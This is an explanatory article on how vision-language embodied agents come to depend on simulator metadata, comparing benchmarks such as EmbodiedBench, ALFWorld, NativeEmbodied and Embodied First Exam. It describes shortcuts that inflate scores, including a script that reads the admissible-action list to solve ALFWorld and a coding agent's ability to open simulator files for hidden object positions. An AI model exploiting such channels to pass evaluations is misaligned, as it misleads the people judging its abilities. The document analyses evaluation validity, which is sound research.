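# How vision-language agents come to depend on simulator metadata, and what this means for understanding an environment

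## What simulator metadata is and what a camera provides instead

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space. Many recent embodied agents make decisions with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, including action commands. Researchers often develop these agents in simulated homes and workshops. To draw a kitchen, a simulator has to store the position and condition of every object, and a program connected to the simulator can read this data. Environment metadata is information taken directly from the simulator's data, such as object names, identifiers, positions, success flags and masks (the exact outlines of objects in the image). An agent that receives this metadata can reach a mug without recognising it in an image, so its score may be a poor guide to how well it sees.

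*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia et al., 2026) divides an embodied agent into a general-purpose model that makes decisions, a body that senses and moves, and a harness, which is all the software around the model. At each decision, the harness assembles the model's input from the goal, the observations so far and the model's earlier outputs. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment, usually a first-person colour image. The model outputs text, which a tool in the harness converts into a command. The body carries out the command, the sensors deliver the next observation, and the harness calls the model again. The text may be a household-level command such as "open fridge", a short program, or a low-level robot command. The paper cites evaluations from 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issued low-level commands directly. In all three cases, the harness determines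 the model's input, and a few lines of code in the harness are enough to add metadata alongside the image.

*Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), which introduced its own simulator, lists several drawbacks of running this loop on physical robots. The real world runs no faster than real time. Poorly trained robots can hurt people or damage themselves, and experiments tie up hardware and rooms. Rare situations are hard to stage, and other laboratories struggle to reproduce the conditions. Dong and colleagues note that a program can configure a simulated room, reset it and run many copies at once, whereas putting a real room back in order takes physical work.

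### One time step in AI2-THOR

AI2-THOR is a simulator of household rooms from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that runs on Unity, a commercial game engine. Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017), in *AI2-THOR*, measured 240 actions per second with eight copies running side by side. At that rate, an agent can take as many actions in six minutes as it would in a full day at one action per second.

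The same paper describes what happens in a single step. A Python program calls the function `controller.step()` with an action, such as `MoveAhead`. Unity carries out the action, captures the view from the agent's camera, and records the current state of the scene's objects. It sends the image and the record back to Python in one package, called an `Event`, and waits for the next call.

Suppose the agent has just stepped towards a closed fridge with an apple inside. The picture arrives in `event.frame`. At 300 by 300 pixels, the resolution Kolve and colleagues used in their speed test, it consists of 270,000 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. None of them is labelled "fridge". The record arrives in `event.metadata`. The table compares some of the record's contents with the picture for this invented scene. The field names come from two pages of the simulator's documentation,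 Ai2's *environment state* and Ai2's *object state changes*.

| Field in the metadata | Content after this step | What the picture offers |
|---|---|---|
| `position` of the fridge | Exact x, y and z coordinates | The fridge's place and apparent size in the frame |
| `isOpen` of the fridge | `False` | A closed door, if the model recognises it as one |
| `receptacleObjectIds` of the fridge | The apple's identifier | Nothing |
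| `position` of the apple | Exact x, y and z coordinates | Nothing |
| `visible` of the apple | `False` | No apple in the frame |
| `lastActionSuccess` | `True` | A view slightly closer to the fridge than before |

The apple has an entry because the record includes objects outside the camera's view. An older Ai2 documentation page describes the `objects` field as an array of all objects in the scene, though Kolve and colleagues make an exception for objects that serve only as clutter. The record also includes properties that a colour image shows poorly or not at all, such as an object's mass in kilograms and whether it is hot, cold or at room temperature.

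The simulator builds each `objectId` from the object's type and position, as in the documentation's example `AlarmClock|-02.08|+00.94|-03.62`. Even a harness that passes a model only a list of raw identifiers therefore gives it each object's type and position.

Ai2 defines an object as `visible` when it is within the camera's frame, close enough to the agent (1.5 metres by default), and hit by a ray from the camera that doesn't hit something else first. A fridge across a large room can therefore appear clearly in the image and still have the value `False`. Because the flag also depends on distance, it gives a model a hint about whether an action can work, which the model would otherwise have to judge from how far away the object looks.

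The metadata also includes success flags. If the agent walks into a wall, the program raises no error and the state stays as it was, but `lastActionSuccess` becomes `False` and `errorMessage` gives the cause. With only a camera, the agent has to notice that the picture looks the same as before and work out why. A program can also query the simulator for information that isn't recorded automatically, such as every position the agent can reach or every pose from which a chosen object counts as visible.

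The simulator returns the picture and the metadata together, and nothing prevents the agent from receiving both. Whoever writes the harness chooses which parts to forward.

### State, observation and metadata

The usual formal model of such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The full state of the world at one moment, *s*, consists of every object, its position and condition, and the agent's pose. An action *a* leads to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The agent never receives *s*, only an observation *o* drawn from a distribution *O*(*o* | *s*). In AI2-THOR, the renderer, the part of the engine that computes the picture, implements *O*.

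Metadata opens a second channel from the state to the agent:

*m* = *g*(*s*)

Here *g* is a lookup that returns some fields of the state as text or numbers, without using the camera. (For `lastActionSuccess` to fit the formula, *s* has to include the simulator's record of the last action and its outcome.) A camera-only agent chooses its next action based on the goal, its past actions and the observations *o*₁, …, *oₜ*. An agent with metadata also uses *m*₁, …, *mₜ*.

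With a noiseless camera, the picture and the metadata are both deterministic functions of the state, but they differ in two ways. First, the metadata gives the fact that the fridge is shut as a single word, while the picture may well contain it spread over thousands of pixel values, from which the model must extract it. Second, rendering discards information. Whatever lies behind a door, behind the agent or in the next room is missing from *o*, though *g* can still return it.

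The term "partially observable" refers to this loss of information. Two kitchens may be identical except that the apple is in the fridge in one and in a cupboard in the other. With the doors closed, both produce the same first image, so better vision cannot tell them apart. To find the apple, the agent has to open the fridge, look, remember the result, and try the cupboard if the apple isn't there. Kolve and colleagues criticised some earlier platforms for exposing the full environment to the agent, since a robot in an apartment does not see the whole apartment. Metadata giving the apple's position spares the agent both recognising the apple and searching for it. If an experiment supplies the position and the score rises, that result alone does not show which of the two tasks was the obstacle.

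### Availability, use and reliance

Metadata reliance means that an agent's success depends on metadata even though its camera could have supplied the same information. The agent's success rate must fall without the metadata, and the images it could collect by looking and moving around must contain enough information for the task. If a task required the exact mass of a sealed box, an agent that read the mass from the simulator would not meet this definition, because camera images could not provide it.

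For ordinary household tasks, the camera images usually contain the information needed, at least for a human viewer who can move the camera. Using only the visual scenes, people succeed at 91% of the tasks in ALFRED, a benchmark of household instructions that runs on AI2-THOR, according to a comparison in *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023).

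The first part is harder to establish, and people often substitute weaker claims for it. Metadata is *available* to an agent if the software provides it, which anyone can check by reading the harness. An agent *uses* metadata if changing a metadata value, with the picture unchanged, would change its action. An agent can use metadata without relying on it. For example, it may read `isOpen: True`, see the open door as well, and do equally well with either one missing. The strongest claim is that an agent *cannot* do the task from its camera. If removing the metadata lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 60%, the agent relies on metadata but still completes most of the tasks by sight. Establishing anything beyond availability takes experiments that remove or alter the metadata.

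Much use of metadata is ordinary and raises no such question. For example, the simulator's record is the natural way to check whether an apple ended up in the fridge. A later revision of *AI2-THOR* (2017) explains that most tasks withhold metadata from the agent because it would make them "too simple and easily solvable with a heuristic". Researchers use it to compute rewards during training, to program experts for an agent to imitate, and to build datasets. Benchmark rules often follow the same division. ALFRED lets entrants use extra information during training, but on its test scenes it permits only colour images and language instructions as input, not depth, masks or other metadata.

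A single project can also use simulator metadata in one phase and cameras in the next. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), a coding agent first writes robot programs in a privileged phase. All camera tools are off, and the agent can access the scene only through calls such as `sim.list_objects` and `sim.get_object_pose`. The agent is instructed to learn task logic that will later run on camera images, and not to write observed positions into its code. The later policy has calibrated cameras and no simulator queries. The agent relies entirely on metadata in the first phase by design, so whether any of that reliance carries over has to be examined in the second.

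### What a real robot has besides a camera

Readings from a robot's own sensors are not metadata, even when they don't come from a camera. Privileged information is any information available in training or testing that the agent's own sensors would not supply in deployment. A real robot can also measure the angles of its joints and the forces on them, which roboticists call proprioception. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for robot-controlling agents built around this distinction. The Standard setting provides joint positions, velocities and torques along with images that include depth, while the Privileged setting gives access to the full simulator state.

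Even a report on whether an action worked can come from the robot itself. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), every action returns a "receipt" with the commanded pose, the pose the arm actually reached, the measured gripper opening, and whether the gripper holds an object. The software derives all of this from joint readings and the motion planner, so the same receipt is available on a physical robot. The receipt serves a similar purpose to AI2-THOR's `lastActionSuccess`, but that value comes from the simulator.

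A map is a similar case. A robot that scanned a home last week can legitimately use the map in this week's task, since its own sensors produced it. But if someone has moved the chair since the scan, the map still shows it in the old place, whereas a simulator's record is correct at every step.

Some quantities are hard to classify as either simulator metadata or sensor data, and benchmarks treat them differently. Savva and colleagues gave their navigation agents an idealised GPS and compass, which reports the agent's position and heading without error. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026, which govern a contest for simulated household robots, list the robot's global pose as privileged information that entrants may not use in evaluation. The BEHAVIOR rules allow depth images, but ALFRED's forbid them. Real robots can carry depth cameras, so depth is not inherently privileged,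 though a simulated depth image may be more accurate than any a real sensor delivers. It is therefore sensible to ask where a deployed robot would get a given input, and how accurate it would be.

### The complaint about earlier agents

In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026) write that VLMs remain limited in environmental understanding, "often failing on interactions or relying on environment metadata during execution". By environmental understanding they mean an agent's capacity to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, and they propose to train it directly into the model. In their introduction, they say that some earlier work needs metadata such as object IDs and masks to execute actions, and they cite only EMMA, the agent that Yang and colleagues built.

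EMMA's dependence on metadata is less obvious than the citation suggests. The agent receives a task instruction and the pixels of the current view, and it answers with a command such as "heat egg 1 with microwave 1". During training, Yang and colleagues extract metadata from the simulator (the objects in view, their relations, what the agent is holding, locations) and turn it into text for a language model, whose actions EMMA learns to imitate. EMMA does not receive this text at test time, but its commands still name objects by number, and the environment must determine which egg and which microwave are meant and how to bring them together. Bang and colleagues presumably have this dependence in mind, since they speak of metadata "to execute actions" and later describe EMMA as relying on "high-level interactions and environment metadata".

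The charge therefore describes how an earlier system was built. Bang and colleagues take EMMA's score from the published results and do not run EMMA, or any other earlier agent, without its metadata. In the terms above, they give grounds for saying that metadata was available and that the action interface used it. They do not measure how much of EMMA's success would remain if the agent had to point to the egg in the image.

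## Object lists, identifiers and search commands

Metadata can reach an agent without appearing in its input. If the harness offers a command such as "find apple", the simulator looks up the apple's position in its own records and takes the agent there. This is an oracle action, a command that the simulator carries out by looking up a hidden answer. The list of available commands can also contain metadata, because the software often compiles it from the objects in the scene.

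### A chilled apple, by named command

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested VLM agents on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. One environment, EB-ALFRED, adapts ALFRED's household tasks and runs on AI2-THOR. At each decision, the model receives the current first-person image, the instruction, a record of its earlier actions with the environment's responses, and a numbered menu of 171 to 298 commands. The commands combine verbs such as "find", "pick up", "open" and "slice" with the names of objects.

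Suppose the instruction is to put a chilled apple on the dining table. Following the pattern of the worked examples in the prompt, a model could answer with this plan:

1. find an Apple
2. pick up the Apple
3. find a Fridge
4. open the Fridge
5. put down the object in hand
6. close the Fridge
7. open the Fridge
8. find an Apple
9. pick up the Apple
10. close the Fridge
11. find a DiningTable
12. put down the object in hand

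Under the prompt's rules, "find" is valid as long as the object is somewhere in the scene. The model may submit up to 20 commands at once, so it can send this whole plan after a single image, even if the image shows no apple. In practice, GPT-4o made a new plan 4.4 times per EB-ALFRED task and carried out 16.3 actions, or about one new image for every four actions.

A record of one EmbodiedBench run, published by Stanford AIMS Lab, shows that the image can matter very little at the start of a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to put a pan with an apple in it in the fridge. It described a kitchen with a steel refrigerator, a tiled floor and some shadows, and mentioned no apple, but its plan began with finding one. Claude failed the task, but this first step was reasonable because the command to find an apple works wherever the apple is.

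In the twelve-step plan, the agent never searches the kitchen. It doesn't have to detect an apple in an image, or work out where the apple is and how to get there. It also doesn't have to tell the apple from a tomato, because the simulator matches the name to the object. If there are several apples, the simulator chooses which one "pick up the Apple" refers to. The agent can even tell how many there are from the menu. The first 162 entries use the same names in every scene, and the rest name additional instances such as `Apple_2` or `Cabinet_3`.

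The rest of the work is mostly planning. The model has to know that chilling requires a fridge, that a closed fridge must be opened first, and that it can hold only one object at a time. Some tasks do require vision, because they identify an object by its colour or by what is next to it. Even so, when Yang and colleagues sorted a sample of GPT-4o's failures in EB-ALFRED, they classed 55% as planning errors, 41% as reasoning errors and only 4% as perception errors. The low share of perception errors is weak evidence that GPT-4o reads images well, because misreading an image would rarely cause a failure in EB-ALFRED. GPT-4o also scored about as well there without images.

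### The same errand with a camera and motion commands

Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, built NativeEmbodied, a benchmark that also runs on AI2-THOR but removes these conveniences. The agent receives the instruction, its past actions and first-person images of 640 by 480 pixels. It moves with commands such as `MoveAhead 0.5` or `RotateRight 30`, choosing the distance in metres or the angle in degrees. Pick-and-place tasks add `PickUp`, `PutIn`, `Open` and `Close`.

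NativeEmbodied's tasks don't include chilling, but an agent given the apple errand there might first see a sink and a stretch of counter. It has to choose which way to turn, examine the next image, and decide whether a round object by the toaster is an apple. If it isn't, the agent has to remember which parts of the room it has covered and perhaps start opening cupboards. Once it recognises an apple, it has to judge the distance and angle, walk over without hitting the table, and get the apple into view at close range. It then has to do much the same for the fridge and the table. NativeEmbodied allows 30 steps for a pick-and-place task, and each small turn uses one.

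Peng and colleagues tested 15 models, all released by mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 came first in all three complex tasks. It answered 52.4% of questions that required exploring a room, completed 38.3% of the pick-and-place tasks, and succeeded in 34.6% of searches, in which the agent must approach a named object and centre it in its view. Claude 4 Sonnet did not complete a single search.

The benchmark also tests the component skills separately. When asked to list the visible objects, with the direction of each and the surface it rested on, the models had F1 scores (a combined measure of omissions and false entries) of 67% to 84%. They did much worse at alignment, where the object is in view from the start and the agent only has to turn until it is centred. GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.8% and o3 in 64.2%. Many of these models could name an object and say roughly where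 it was, but could not use that information to choose the right rotation.

NativeEmbodied also gives some indication of how much oracle navigation helps. Its planning test uses the same kind of pick-and-place task but replaces the motion commands with navigation commands that the agent can call directly.

| Model | Pick-and-place with motion commands | Pick-and-place with direct navigation |
|---|---|---|
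| o3 | 38.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.3% | 37.8% |

Each of these models gained about 30 points or more, although the planning test allowed 20 steps instead of 30. With direct navigation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as in EB-ALFRED (56.3% and 64.0%), though the two benchmarks' tasks differ.

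In another experiment, Peng and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one kind of help at a time. A text description of the objects in each image, generated from the simulator's segmentation, barely improved its results. A ready-made list of subtasks and permission to teleport to any visible object each helped with exploration and pick-and-place. A `LookAt` command that automatically centred a visible object helped most with search.

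Peng and colleagues conclude that advanced VLMs already have sufficient visual capabilities, which is a generous reading of an experiment on one model. The text listed only objects in the frame, so it could not have helped the agent find an apple behind a door. Judging how far to turn towards an apple also depends on reading the image, even if the benchmark classifies it as alignment. The experiment does suggest that a list of visible objects helps such an agent less than a command that takes it to them.

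### Interfaces that supply part of the answer

Many interfaces fall between "find apple" and pure motion commands. EmbodiedBench's Habitat environment, EB-Habitat, offers 70 fixed commands, and its 16 navigation targets are all furniture or fixtures, such as the sofa or the left kitchen counter. To fetch an apple, the agent has to search these places until it finds one. It may not have to recognize the apple, though, because "pick up the apple" is always available, so it could try that command at every stop and rely on the response. Unlike a list of apples, the list of furniture could come from a robot's own map.

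Another option is to leave movement to the agent but list nearby objects. In the ALFRED set-up of *AgentSpec* (2026), the agent receives first-person images and a structured list of visible objects within 1.5 metres. The agent still has to get close to an apple, but the list then names it.

Identifiers such as `apple 1` also let the agent recognize the apple on the counter as the one it saw five steps ago. With images alone, the agent has to work this out from appearance and location, which is difficult if the kitchen contains two similar apples.

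Masks connect a command to a region of the image. For an action such as picking up an apple, ALFRED's original interface requires the agent to supply a mask showing which pixels belong to the apple. The agent has located the apple by sight if the mask comes from a detector running on the camera image, but if the mask comes from the simulator, the simulator has already located the apple for the agent.

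In EmbodiedBench's manipulation tasks, a robot arm moves objects on a table, and the image shows a numbered box around each object. The prompt lists 3D coordinates under the same numbers. To pick up a star, for example, the model has to read the number on the star's box and look up the matching coordinates. The boxes come from YOLO, an object detector that could also run on a real robot's images, so the boxes themselves are not privileged information.

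In early 2025, Yang and colleagues removed the boxes from the basic subset of these tasks. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 39.6% to 27.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 37.5% to 29.2%. The subset has 48 tasks, so GPT-4o completed six fewer and Claude four fewer. Both models evidently benefited from the boxes, but they still completed most of the tasks they had before.

Even with the boxes, misidentified objects accounted for 22% of GPT-4o's sampled failures in manipulation. The boxes improved results in EB-ALFRED but lowered them in EmbodiedBench's navigation tasks, possibly because they hid cues about the room's layout.

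### ALFWorld and the move from images to text

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-documented case of replacing a scene with named objects. It builds on ALFRED, in which the agent sees images and takes physical actions, and turns six of ALFRED's seven task types into text games. It describes each scene in a formal planning language and uses TextWorld, an engine for text games, to generate a playable version. The game begins with a list of all the furniture. When the player goes somewhere, a template produces a sentence naming what is there, such as a mug 1 and a tomato 1 on table 1.

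Chilling an apple is a shorter task in this version. The agent goes from place to place until an apple appears in the text, takes it, goes to the fridge, and cools it with a single command. The agent has to search for the apple itself, unlike with EB-ALFRED's "find", but it doesn't have to recognize objects because they are already named in the text.

Shridhar and colleagues wanted agents to learn in text and then act in the rendered rooms. Their agent, BUTLER, combined a text-trained planner, an object detector that converted each camera image into the game's template sentences, and a controller that navigated the room using a ready-made map. They also tested BUTLER with the simulator's true object data instead of the detector, and with teleportation instead of walking. The success rates below are for an agent trained on all six task types.

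| Condition | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| Rendered rooms, true object data and teleportation | 37% | 26% |
| Rendered rooms, detector and map-based walking | 19% | 10% |

In new rooms, BUTLER's success rate fell 9 percentage points when it moved from text to the rendered world with perfect information, and another 16 when it had to use the detector and walk. The smaller drop partly reflects physical limits that the text game ignores, such as a large pot not fitting in the microwave. The larger drop combines the effects of vision and movement, because the experiment replaced both at once. Neither drop therefore measures the effect of poor perception alone. Agents that worked directly from image features did even worse, succeeding in at most 6% of tasks in new rooms.

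Scores in the text game have since risen close to the maximum. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) reports 98.7% on the 134 test tasks and describes the benchmark as saturated. The same table gives 4% to 22% for four VLMs from 2023, and 82% for EMMA, the agent trained with help from simulator text. These agents differ in models and training, so their scores are a poor measure of the gap between text and images. *RoboAgent* (2026) offers a closer comparison because it runs the same planner in both versions. The text version was easier for the planner, and the paper names visual recognition as one of the main remaining limits. In the text version, the planner checks whether the target is present by looking for its name in a list.

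Even the visual version of ALFWorld normally supplies a text description with each image. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) warns that a VLM agent may rely heavily on that text instead of the image. It removes the description, as the earlier GTR project did, and notes that this makes the task harder.

Simulator metadata also reaches agents less conspicuously, through the list of currently allowed actions. BUTLER composed its commands word by word, but many later agents receive such a list at every step. A typical prompt, reproduced in *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026), gives the current observation and then the "admissible actions of the current situation". Chen and Chen point out in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) that this list includes taking a bowl from cabinet 4 only if the bowl is there. An agent can therefore detect the bowl without reading the cabinet's description.

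Chen and Chen wrote a simple script that visits furniture in an order based on where each type of object usually was in the training games, and checks the action list for the target at each stop. It solved all 134 test games in new rooms, while the expert program supplied with ALFWorld solved 90.3%. When Chen and Chen added false "take" actions for the target at every stop, the script's success rate fell to 18.7%. A version that read the descriptions instead of the action list still solved every game.

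They then tested language models trained on the game. The strongest, with 7 billion parameters, solved 91.8% of the test games under normal conditions, 74.6% with every description blanked out, 83.6% with the false actions added, and 23.9% with both changes. The model therefore used both channels, but could still solve most games with only one of them intact. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format, since the training data contained no false actions. These are text agents, and both of their channels come from the simulator's state, so the experiment cannot show how much an agent with a camera would rely on metadata. It does show that deleting the scene description is not enough to remove the metadata if the action list stays.

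### What a planning score covers

These interfaces have a sound purpose, which is to separate planning mistakes from failures of perception. If an agent with only a camera fails to deliver a chilled apple, it may have planned badly or may never have noticed the apple, and a single success rate doesn't distinguish the two. If the simulator locates the apple through "find", an agent that serves it warm has made a planning mistake. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compares language models as task planners, so it can reasonably leave perception to the simulator. Yang and colleagues later built EB-ALFRED on LoTa-Bench's simulator, and a benchmark for vision-driven agents thereby inherited a search command designed for planners.

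Shridhar and colleagues also saw practical benefits in the separation. It let researchers improve the planner, the detector and the controller independently, and training in text was about seven times as fast as training in the rendered world. An agent trained only in text succeeded in 34.3% of tasks in new rooms, compared with 23.1% for one trained in the rendered world, when both had perfect perception.

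An agent with oracle search may still need images. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) provides a `FIND` command that brings any object into view, and its simulator picks a drawer large enough for whatever the agent is holding. But the environment reports only whether each action succeeded, so the agent has to see whether the mug is dirty or the sink is full to know what to do next. Most of the models tested more than doubled their success rate when they received images. The benchmark removes search and navigation but still tests whether an agent can adjust its plan to what it sees, which is what its designers say it measures.

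A planning score doesn't show that an agent can find things, or predict how well a robot without a "find" command would do. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, count both global object lists and category-wide "find" among the tools that are hard to build on a physical robot. Comparisons between types of task can also mislead. Yang and colleagues conclude that current models "excel at high-level tasks but struggle with low-level manipulation", but in EmbodiedBench the high-level tasks are also the ones with commands that take the agent where it needs to go. In NativeEmbodied, o3's success rate at putting an object in its place was 72.5% with direct navigation and 38.3% without it, although the goal was equally high-level in both cases.

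## Exact object positions and unlimited resets

A simulator can supply just an apple's position and leave the movement to the agent, instead of carrying out a "find apple" command. The *Embodied First Exam*, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2026, measures how much exact positions help the strongest current agents. Its 1,156 tasks use 47 simulated robots and range from household chores to furniture assembly and ball games. The agents are coding agents, meaning general-purpose models in a harness that lets them write and run programs. They have no "find" command, and in most tasks they set targets for the robot's joints or gripper themselves.

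### Three settings for the same task

Each task comes in up to three settings, with the same starting scene, success rule and time limit.

In the Privileged setting, the agent and the simulator share a container, an isolated software environment with its own files. The agent can read every object's position and orientation, reset the scene as often as it likes, and in some suites call planning routines from the original benchmark. In most tasks it then submits a recording of robot commands, which a separate program replays from the original starting scene. Moving a mug by editing the simulator's state doesn't affect the replay, because the recording contains only the robot's commands.

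In the Standard setting, the simulator runs in a separate container, which the agent reaches through a few fixed calls. These return the robot's specifications, calibrated colour and depth images, and joint readings, or carry out a short sequence of movements. They never return object poses, masks, scene files or the success rule. The simulation pauses while the agent thinks. The Realtime setting uses the same calls, but the simulation keeps running, so a thrown ball keeps falling while the agent thinks.

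Separate containers are necessary because a coding agent can run any program on its computer, and could open the simulator's files to read the apple's position even when the prompt omits metadata. Wang and colleagues therefore share no writable storage between the containers and, in all but one suite, allow network access only to the model's provider and software package sites. The agent still receives some simulator data. In one suite of puzzles, the Standard interface reports how far simulated parts penetrate each other, which no ordinary robot sensor measures.

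Unlimited resets are also privileged access, but they are not metadata, because a reset returns the simulator to an earlier state while reading metadata leaves the state unchanged. Resets make trial and error easier without revealing where the apple is. If the gripper closes on air, the agent learns that its estimate was wrong and can try again from an identical scene. A robot in a real kitchen has to continue from whatever the failed attempt left behind, such as a broken glass. The Standard setting allows no resets by default, though nine suites allow between 3 and 50.

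### The same tasks with and without privileged access

Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on a core set of 456 hard tasks, 391 of which exist in both the Privileged and the Standard setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, solved 303 of the 391 (77%) with privileged access and 116 (30%) without it. It solved 112 tasks in both settings, 191 only in the Privileged setting, and 4 only in the Standard setting, and failed 84 in both. Kimi 3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, solved 147 tasks (38%) with privileged access and 34 (9%) without it.

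Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59% of the Privileged tests and 25% of the Standard tests, while Gemini 4 Argon solved 43% and 24%. The Standard figures cover all 456 core tasks, so each model's two scores are not exactly comparable. Gemini's drop is smaller partly because its provider's content filter stopped 108 of its failed Privileged attempts, compared with 36 in the Standard setting.

The Standard scores understate what these agents can generally do with sensors, because the core set leaves out tasks that Wang and colleagues judged easy or that a screening agent had solved. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 92% of 100 easier manipulation tasks in *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) using camera images, the robot's own state and feedback on its actions.

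### Adding object state and resets separately

The Privileged setting differs from the Standard setting in several ways, so the 47-point gap doesn't show how much exact positions contribute. To find out, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra again with one or both of two features added to the Standard interface. The first was a query for each object's position, orientation, size, bounding box and velocity, as well as how far doors and drawers were open. The second was unlimited resets, including the option to save the simulator's state at any moment and return to it later.

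| Access | Success on the 391 tasks | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard interface | 28% | – |
| With exact object state | 45% | 17 |
| With unlimited resets and saved states | 53% | 25 |
| With both | 68% | 40 |
| Privileged setting | 77% | 49 |

The baseline is 28% instead of 30% because these runs used the Realtime version of 50 tasks in which timing is essential.

The separate gains add up to 42 points (17 + 25) and the joint gain is 40, so the two features contribute almost independently. Exact positions added 15 points even when GPT-6 Astra already had resets (68 − 53). They would have added little if it had used resets mainly to find out where objects were. Resets added 23 points when it already had exact positions (68 − 45).

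Exact state alone closes about 35% of the 49-point gap to the Privileged setting, resets close 51%, and both together close 82%. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the remainder comes from other privileges, such as advancing the physics one step at a time and calling planning routines.

GPT-6 Astra used the resets mainly to practise difficult moments. In the run with resets, 14% of its 206 successes came in the first episode, while 66% came in an episode that started from a saved state. Gemini 4 Argon did something similar in the Privileged version of a football slalom, where it saved exact states, tried out kicks in eight parallel processes and passed all 13 checkpoints. In the Standard version, its position estimates from a fixed camera were about 9 cm off to one side, and it got past four poles in its best episode.

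These gains come from one agent with one attempt per test, and another agent's gains could be quite different. The harness also affects the results. On the 456 Standard tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. That 12-point difference is not much smaller than the gain from exact object state.

The fall from 45% to 28% without object state meets one condition for metadata reliance. The other condition is that the agent's sensors could have supplied the same information, and this seems to hold for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 64 Standard tests that GPT-6 Astra failed, although all three models had access to the same sensors. But 392 of the exam's 1,156 tasks have no reference solution, so it is unclear whether every task can be solved from sensor readings.

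The gain also doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra was unable to see the objects. A query returns an exact position at once, while an agent that works from depth images must spend some of its limited time measuring. Such an agent might locate an object correctly and still run out of time, or be a centimetre off when the task allows an error of only a few millimetres.

### Where exact state helps

Wang and colleagues had coding agents divide 427 core tasks into stages and label where each failed attempt went wrong. Putting a tomato in a closed fridge, for example, has three stages: opening the door, placing the tomato inside and shutting the door. A stage is *precise* if it requires a tight fit, a particular pose or path, or contact with a moving object. It is *coarse* if the robot only has to grasp something, reach a region or container, or operate a mechanism such as a door.

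Across the eight agents, precise and coarse stages both had a 22% failure rate in the Privileged setting. In the Standard setting, the rate was 56% for precise stages and 38% for coarse ones.

GPT-6 Astra had 91 labelled Standard failures at precise stages and 97 at coarse stages. The next table shows how many of those tests each later run solved. Some of the tests would be solved on any second attempt, and the first row gives a rough estimate of that share. It comes from a run with no added features, in which the interface also stopped reporting success.

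| Later run | Failures at precise stages solved | Failures at coarse stages solved |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate rerun | 19% | 14% |
| With exact object state | 21% | 34% |
| With unlimited resets and saved states | 36% | 44% |
| With both | 47% | 67% |
| Privileged setting | 73% | 60% |

Exact state solved about 19 more failures than the rerun did at coarse stages, but only about 2 more at precise stages, where resets solved about 16 more. When the agent could also retry, though, exact state raised the share solved at precise stages from 36% to 47%.

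Poor perception seems to cause many of the failures in coarse stages, and poor motor control many of those in precise stages. An agent that knows exactly where a box is can usually reach it, but one that knows exactly where a lock is can still fail to insert the key.

However, perception can also cause failures at precise stages. When Claude Opus 5.5 tried to fit the front guard of a fan in the Standard setting, it held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the axis, and the task allows at most 5. The labelling agents attributed this to a wrong estimate of how the guard sat in the hand. In most cases the cause is less clear, because the agents worked from videos and logs, where a wrong estimate and a wrong movement can look the same. For 47% of the failures analysed, they could give no cause more specific than "Control".

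The two groups of failures also come from different kinds of task. Of the 97 coarse failures, 38 are in BEHAVIOR-1K, a suite of household activities, while most of the precise failures involve athletics, tool use with a robotic hand, or puzzles. BEHAVIOR-1K is among the suites where the state query helped most, so exact positions may matter more for household tasks than the result for precise stages suggests.

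### Position, shape and movement

Exact state may also help little at stages that require precision, because a position and a bounding box leave out most of an object's shape. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 90 puzzles, such as separating hooked parts or threading a rope. With three runs per task, GPT-6 Astra solved 86% of the puzzles with privileged access and 43% without it. The two studies are not independent, since they share several researchers and the exam includes a suite of RoboARC puzzles.

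The researchers then chose 15 puzzles with rigid parts that GPT-6 Astra had solved only with privileged access. Its success rate on these was 24% with the Standard interface. Exact poses added 4 percentage points and exact shapes added 13, but both together added 36, about twice the sum of the separate gains. To pull one hook past another, the agent needs to know how much room there is between them, which depends on both pose and shape. Each condition had only 45 attempts, and the extra joint gain of 18 points has a standard error of 9. The gains would probably be smaller across the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose puzzles on which privileged access had already made a difference.

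Wang, Lyu and colleagues also compared seven agents' written measurements with the simulator's values. The best estimate of a part's position in each trial was typically 1.5 mm off, while the best estimate of its extent was typically 13.9 mm off on the worst side. Both figures understate the agents' usual error because they use only the best estimate from each trial. Still, the agents apparently estimated a part's position much more accurately than its extent. This is a weakness in perception, but it can easily look like poor control. In the study's failure labels, a misjudged shape appears as a plan that collides or a grip that slips, and only 5% of failed attempts in the Standard setting count as perception errors.

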